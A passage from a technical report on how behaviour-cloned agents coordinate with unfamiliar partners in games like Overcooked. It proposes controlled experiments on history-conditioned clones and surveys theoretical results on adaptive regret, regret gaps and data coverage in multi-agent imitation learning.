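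These measures don't directly show how far a partner is from the people an agent learned from. ZSC-Eval measures differences among the test partners' best responses, and its event counts ignore order. In the game of Left and Right, a partner who alternates and one who plays at random choose each side equally often, but a clone that sees past actions does much worse with the one who alternates. A study of how agents use a partner's past actions therefore needs a measure that includes sequences of actions.

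### A design that could separate the causes

A more decisive version of the Delft experiment would train five kinds of clone on the same recordings. One would receive only the current state. Three would also receive the last five actions of the agent, the partner or both. The fifth would receive ten actions copied from random moments in the recordings, which would be as varied as a real history but unrelated to the current game.

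Every clone would have the same network, training schedule and number of inputs, with a constant code in any unused inputs. The researchers would train each kind of clone on several amounts of data, such as 4, 8, 16 and 100 games. There are too few original recordings for the largest size, so the researchers would need new human games or simulated players with known habits. Alternatively, they could repeat the experiment in Level-Based Foraging, a simpler game for which *JaxAHT* includes 1,299 games by 180 people.

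Suppose that the average scores of separate training runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, or one soup. With one run per design, the difference between two designs has a standard error of about 28 points. With 30 runs each, it is

20 × √(2/30) ≈ 5 points

Training five kinds of clone on four amounts of data, with 30 runs of each combination, produces 600 networks per kitchen, which is feasible for networks this small. *JaxAHT* reports training 300 copies of a more complicated agent on one graphics card in about two hours.

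Test partners should vary separately in the states they create and in how they act in familiar states. For example, a partner that leaves useless plates on counters but otherwise moves like a person mainly changes the states, while one that follows a human route with extra pauses mainly changes the history of recent actions. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* describes partners that differ in speed, and others that act at random between 5 and 95 per cent of the time. Varying the rate of random actions is less useful here because it changes skill, states and histories together. Some partners should also have habits that last the whole game, because otherwise the clones would have little to gain from history.

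Researchers could measure how much each partner differs from the recorded people by pairing every partner with the same memoryless agent and training a classifier to tell these games from the recordings. If the classifier succeeds using the current state alone, the states are unfamiliar. If it improves when it also receives the partner's last five actions, the partner's behaviour is unfamiliar even in familiar states. Both measurements should use games left out of the classifier's training.

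The most informative control would change the clone's input without changing the real partner. At each timestep, the researchers would replace the partner's last five actions in that input with those of a recorded human partner in the same state. The replacement actions must be consistent with the partner's current position, so timesteps without a close match can't provide a clean comparison. The reverse control would give the clone an unfamiliar partner's recent actions while it plays with a familiar partner.

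In the game of Left and Right, the first control would remove both the harm and the benefit of seeing one past action. With its history replaced, the clone would score 0.50, the same as a memoryless clone, up from 0.18 with an alternating partner and down from 0.70 with a familiar partner.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The clone misreads its partner | Adding only the partner's actions lowers the score, especially when they are unfamiliar for the state. A familiar replacement history restores it. |
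| The partner creates unfamiliar states | All clones lose about equally as the states become less familiar, and replacing the history makes little difference. |
| The clone copies itself | Adding only its own actions lowers the score, even with familiar partners. |
| There is too little data for the longer input | The loss shrinks with more recordings, and unrelated actions do about as much harm as real ones. |
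| Unequal training or an unlucky run caused the Delft result | The loss disappears with equal training and many runs. |

More than one explanation may hold. A clone might misread its partner, block the way and then lose most of its points in the unfamiliar states that result. Researchers could test for this by replacing the history from the start in some games and, in others, only after the pair has reached unfamiliar states. If only the early replacement helps, the misreading started the problem, even though most of the points were lost later. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts blocked moves per delivery, and recording when these blocks occur would help show whether they come before the unfamiliar states.

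## What can be guaranteed with a partner nobody has seen?

Researchers can only test an agent with partners they have thought of. A guarantee would also cover partners nobody has tried, but it requires assumptions about how those partners behave and what the recordings contain. Such guarantees are hard to obtain because a policy that depends on history needs a response to a vast number of possible histories, and because a partner who departs from the recorded way of playing can take the game into situations that are not in the recordings.

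### Counting histories

Histories are easiest to count in a repeated game, where two players face the same choice in every round. If each player has N actions, a round has A = N² possible outcomes, and t rounds have Aᵗ possible histories. With two actions each, there are four outcomes per round, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories after five rounds and more than a million after ten.

A person could respond differently to each of these histories. A clone that assumes nothing about how the responses are related can predict the response to a history only if that history appears in the recordings. If all 1,024 histories were equally likely, 1,024 recorded games would leave out about 37 per cent of them, and it would take about 4,700 games to reduce that to 1 per cent. Without further assumptions, the data needed to imitate an adaptive player therefore grows exponentially with the length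 of the game. Real players produce some histories more often than others, so the common ones are easier to learn, but an unfamiliar partner may produce mostly rare ones.

A short window stops this growth. A clone given only the last two rounds has 16 possible inputs, however long the game lasts. But this assumes that nothing earlier affects what the recorded people do next. The assumption fails for someone who stops cooperating for good after a bad first round, because by round 20 the window no longer includes that round. Even a short window can be too large for the data, which may have been part of the problem with BC3 and BC4.

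### Learning from people who cooperate well

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, study how much less data an agent needs if the recorded people are good at cooperating. In their repeated game of T rounds, each player has a private type that determines its payoffs. They call a population socially intelligent if its members are consistent and compatible.

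A consistent player does nearly as well as it would have done with the best single action in hindsight, whatever its partner does. If the player chose a₁, a₂ and so on, the partner chose b₁, b₂ and so on, and G(a, b) is the player's payoff, then with high probability

maxₐ Σₜ [G(a, bₜ) − G(aₜ, bₜ)] ≤ εT

for some small ε. Compatibility concerns pairs. Any two members of the population must earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and no other equilibrium may be better for both.

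Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Suppose two players earn 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Consistent players can keep choosing B forever, since neither gains by switching alone. Loftin and colleagues show that an agent can't learn to cooperate well from some consistent but incompatible populations, even with unlimited recordings. In a population that is compatible but not consistent, a partner may punish one mistake for the rest of the game, so the agent has to copy the population's members almost perfectly.

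Even a socially intelligent population can be hard to join. Its members might begin each game with a k-round handshake that reveals their types, and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an outsider. There are N²ᵏ possible handshake histories. If they are equally likely and the recordings contain M of them, the agent fails with probability

(1 − 1/Nᵏ)(1 − M/N²ᵏ)

With two actions and five rounds, there are 1,024 possible histories of play. An agent that has seen half of them fails 48 per cent of the time, and it must see about 970 to bring the failure rate down to 5 per cent. When the agent fails, the partner can lose everything it could have earned.

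The agent only has to imitate for part of the game. Loftin and colleagues propose that it copy the population for the first m rounds and then commit to a fixed, possibly randomized, strategy. It chooses this strategy so that the partner's best reply gives the partner at least as high a payoff as it got in the first m rounds. A consistent partner will do nearly as well as that best reply, so the agent no longer needs to know how a member of the population would have continued. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) makes the same argument for conversational agents.

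The exponential part of the data requirement is then N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, which doesn't depend on the length of the game. With two actions and m = 5, it is 4,096 whether the game lasts 20 rounds or 2,000. Imitating all 20 rounds of the shorter game would raise it to about 4.4 trillion.

These savings don't make the guarantee practical. The bound also includes an imitation error of

N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ |Θ| m² log(K) / K

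where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| the number of types. With two types and m = 5, an error of 0.1 requires about 36 million games, more than 200 times the number in the Diplomacy collection of Paquette and colleagues. The bound gives a number that is sufficient, and far fewer games may be enough in practice.

The result concerns history itself, because the new partner comes from the same population as the recorded players. Human game data fits its assumptions only loosely. The recordings must include each player's private type, and the players must be consistent with every possible partner, which is a strong assumption about ordinary Overcooked players. The kitchen also changes with every action, unlike the game in the model. The guarantee also doesn't cover the partners with whom BC3 and BC4 did worst. A self-play agent with a fixed traffic direction doesn't look for a good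 reply, so committing to the opposite direction would only cause more collisions.

### Partners who adapt

Without recordings, the agent has to learn about its partner during the game. Niemantsverdriet's two supervisors had already shown that no learning method can do this reliably with every adaptive partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study endless repeated games in which the agent knows the payoffs but not the partner's policy σ. They compare the agent's policy π with the best strategy e from a given list, such as "always Left":

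adaptive regret = maxₑ V(e, σ) − V(π, σ)

where V is the long-run average payoff. The comparison takes into account that the partner would have behaved differently if the agent had followed e from the start.

The first example has two possible partners. Alice chooses action 1 or 2, and Bob chooses 1, 2 or a safe action. Alice earns 2 points if they match, nothing if they don't, and 1 point whenever Bob plays safe. One version of Bob plays 1 until Alice plays 2, and then plays safe forever. The other plays 2 until Alice plays 1, and then plays safe forever. Remembering Bob's moves can't help Alice, because her first move would make one of the two Bobs play safe forever, and she has to choose it before she has any evidence about which Bob she has met. Her best option is to pick an action at random and keep to it, which earns 1.5 points on average instead of the 2 she could earn if she knew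 which Bob she had met.

Most teammates are more forgiving than that, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners with whom a mistake never does permanent damage. If the agent commits to any strategy on the list, its long-run payoff is the same whatever happened before. Even then, for every learning method there is a partner with whom the agent falls short by at least about

½ ((N − 2)/N)²

in a game where the players earn a point for choosing the same one of N actions. The shortfall is at least 0.06 points per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten.

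The proof constructs a partner tailored to the learning method. This partner starts by choosing at random. If the method eventually settles on one action, the partner waits until the method has almost certainly settled, then reliably matches only an action that the method was unlikely to settle on. If the method keeps switching, the partner will match whichever action the agent uses, but only after the agent has used it for longer than it is likely to. In both cases, the agent mostly sees random behaviour and has no way to learn what would have worked.

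Guarantees are possible if there is a fixed limit on how long the agent must try a strategy before its payoff becomes clear. Such a limit exists, for example, when the partner reacts only to the agent's last k actions. This is the short-window assumption again, now applied to the new partner instead of the recorded people. A partner who learns in an ordinary way can violate it. If the partner always copies the action the agent has used most often, then after 100 rounds of Left, the agent has to play Right more than 100 times before the partner follows.

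This result concerns both history and unfamiliar partners, but it involves no human data. Its worst-case partner is also unlike a human teammate, because it knows the agent's learning method in advance and may follow a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether any learning method could succeed with every partner a computer could implement. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they expect to gain from it, which would exclude many of the strangest cases.

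### The same score and a larger loss

A partner who deviates can also cause trouble for an agent that ignores history. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator, such as a route-planning app, that learns from recordings which action to recommend to each player. Let πᴱ be the recommendations in the recordings and π the learned ones. Jᵢ(π) is player i's expected reward if everyone follows π, and Jᵢ(π, d) is its reward if it deviates according to some rule d while the others follow π. Two quantities compare the learned recommendations with the recorded ones:

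value gap = maxᵢ [Jᵢ(πᴱ) − Jᵢ(π)]

regret gap = R(π) − R(πᴱ), where R(π) = maxᵢ max_d [Jᵢ(π, d) − Jᵢ(π)]

The value gap measures how much worse off a player is when everyone follows the recommendations. R(π) is the most that any player could gain by deviating from them, and the regret gap measures how much larger that gain is under the learned recommendations.

An invented example shows how far the value gap and the regret gap can differ. Two players each earn a point per round for ten rounds by following a recorded routine. In the first round, player A could earn its point in a different way that leads to a situation the recordings never show. The recorded player B would have blocked A there, leaving A with nothing for the other nine rounds. A clone of B has no data for this situation and may give way, in which case A would earn 2 points in each of those nine rounds. The clone matches the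 recordings perfectly, so the value gap is zero. But if it gives way, A earns 19 points by deviating instead of 10 by following the routine, so the regret gap is nine. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the game even when the learned policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the recorded one.

The reason becomes clear if one splits the gain from deviating into three parts:

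Jᵢ(π, d) − Jᵢ(π) = [Jᵢ(π, d) − Jᵢ(πᴱ, d)] + [Jᵢ(πᴱ, d) − Jᵢ(πᴱ)] + [Jᵢ(πᴱ) − Jᵢ(π)]

The last bracket is small when the imitation is good. The middle bracket depends only on the recorded players. The first bracket compares how the learned and recorded policies respond to the deviation, and the recordings may contain no evidence about that.

In a game with a shared score, regret can fail to measure any of the loss. Suppose a new partner takes the game to the unrecorded situation out of habit. With the recorded person as B, both players would have kept earning their points there, but the clone gets stuck and each player loses nine points. Regret remains zero because nobody gained by deviating. The loss appears only in the first bracket, which is now −9. For play with unfamiliar teammates, this bracket matters more than the regret gap.

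Tang and colleagues' policies depend only on the current state, so their result concerns partners who deviate, not the effect of conditioning on history. It also differs from the accumulation of small errors in cloning, because here the clone makes no errors on the recorded path. The missing data is a realistic problem for human recordings, because people who cooperate smoothly leave few examples of how they would handle a partner who doesn't.

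### What the recordings have to cover

One way to close the gap is to require recordings that cover every state. If the recorded players visit each state with a frequency of at least β, Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap of a clone is at most of the order

εuH/β

where ε is the clone's average error on the recordings, u limits what a single deviation can cost, and H is the length of the game. Since the frequencies add up to 1, β can't exceed one divided by the number of states. With 1,000 states, an error of 0.001, u = 1 and 400 timesteps, the bound is at least 400, or a point for every timestep, so it guarantees practically nothing. Treating the history as part of the state makes matters worse. In the five-round game, β can be at most 1/1,024.

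Tang and colleagues also describe two methods that avoid the division by β. One gives more weight to recorded states that become common under deviations, but it still needs every state to appear in the data. The other queries the expert about what it would do after each possible deviation, which requires no coverage but many answers from the expert.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, weaken the coverage requirement for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The recordings only have to cover states that a player would reach by responding as well as possible to the other player's clone. The measure of coverage is the largest ratio

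C = maxₛ (frequency of state s after the deviation) / (frequency of s in the recordings)

If a deviation makes some state 20 times as common as in the recordings, C is at least 20. If the recordings omit a state that the deviation reaches, C is infinite. The number of games that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to C². Freihaut and colleagues also construct a game with infinite C in which no method that relies only on recordings succeeds, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

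*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show that an opponent can exploit a cloned player even when the recordings cover every state that a sensible opponent would visit against the original players. From the first state, player 2 can move to a second, where nothing happens, or to a third, where the players choose sides of a coin and player 1 has the advantage. Going to the third state is a mistake against a competent player 1, so the recordings never show it. A clone of player 1 therefore never learns how to play in that state, and player 2 can profit by moving to it.

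In such games, any method that uses only recordings needs data at least proportional to C_max/ε², where C_max also covers these foolish deviations and ε is now the exploitability the designer will accept. Cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε². The lower bound means that a better way of learning from the same recordings can't remove the dependence on coverage, but questioning the expert during training can. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues propose a method that needs four times as many questions to halve ε, while the earlier method needs 256 times as many.

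*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) shows that the requirement is easier to meet when a limited set of features describes the game, because the recordings then have to cover the features instead of every combination of state and action. The 64 numbers Carroll and colleagues use to describe an Overcooked kitchen are similar features, but the theorem applies only to games that are linear in their features, and nobody has shown this for an Overcooked kitchen.

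A different condition concerns the players. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove a guarantee without full coverage for recorded players whose strategies are dominant, meaning that each is best whatever the others do. The best way to deviate against the clones is then to play as the recorded player did, which keeps the game in states where the clones have data. With n players, an average cloning error of ε and a discount factor of γ, the most that a player can gain by deviating is of the order

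nε/(1 − γ)²

Some choices in Overcooked hardly depend on the partner. A finished soup needs delivering whoever the partner is, as in the state tests of Knott and colleagues. Conventions are different, because the better way around a counter depends on which way the partner goes. Bergerault and colleagues show that copying where players go without copying what they do can fail. In their cooperative example, a learned pair visits three states exactly as often as the recorded pair but loses a point per round instead of earning two thirds of a point on average.

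These results on equilibria, like the work of Tang and colleagues, concern deviating partners and policies without memory. They also assume that the recorded players were in equilibrium, which is doubtful for the people in the Overcooked recordings. Most of the results treat the deviating player as an opponent.

The idea of coverage still applies when a history-conditioned clone plays with an odd but well-meaning teammate. If the clone departs from what the recorded people would do on a fraction ε of recorded inputs, and no input is more than C times as common with the new partner as in the recordings, then the clone departs from human play on at most a fraction Cε of the new inputs. Adding history can raise C but never lower it. With the alternating partner in the game of Left and Right, C is 1 for a clone that sees one past move and about 123 for a clone that sees five. A low C does not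 guarantee a good score, because it only keeps the clone close to what the recorded people would have done.
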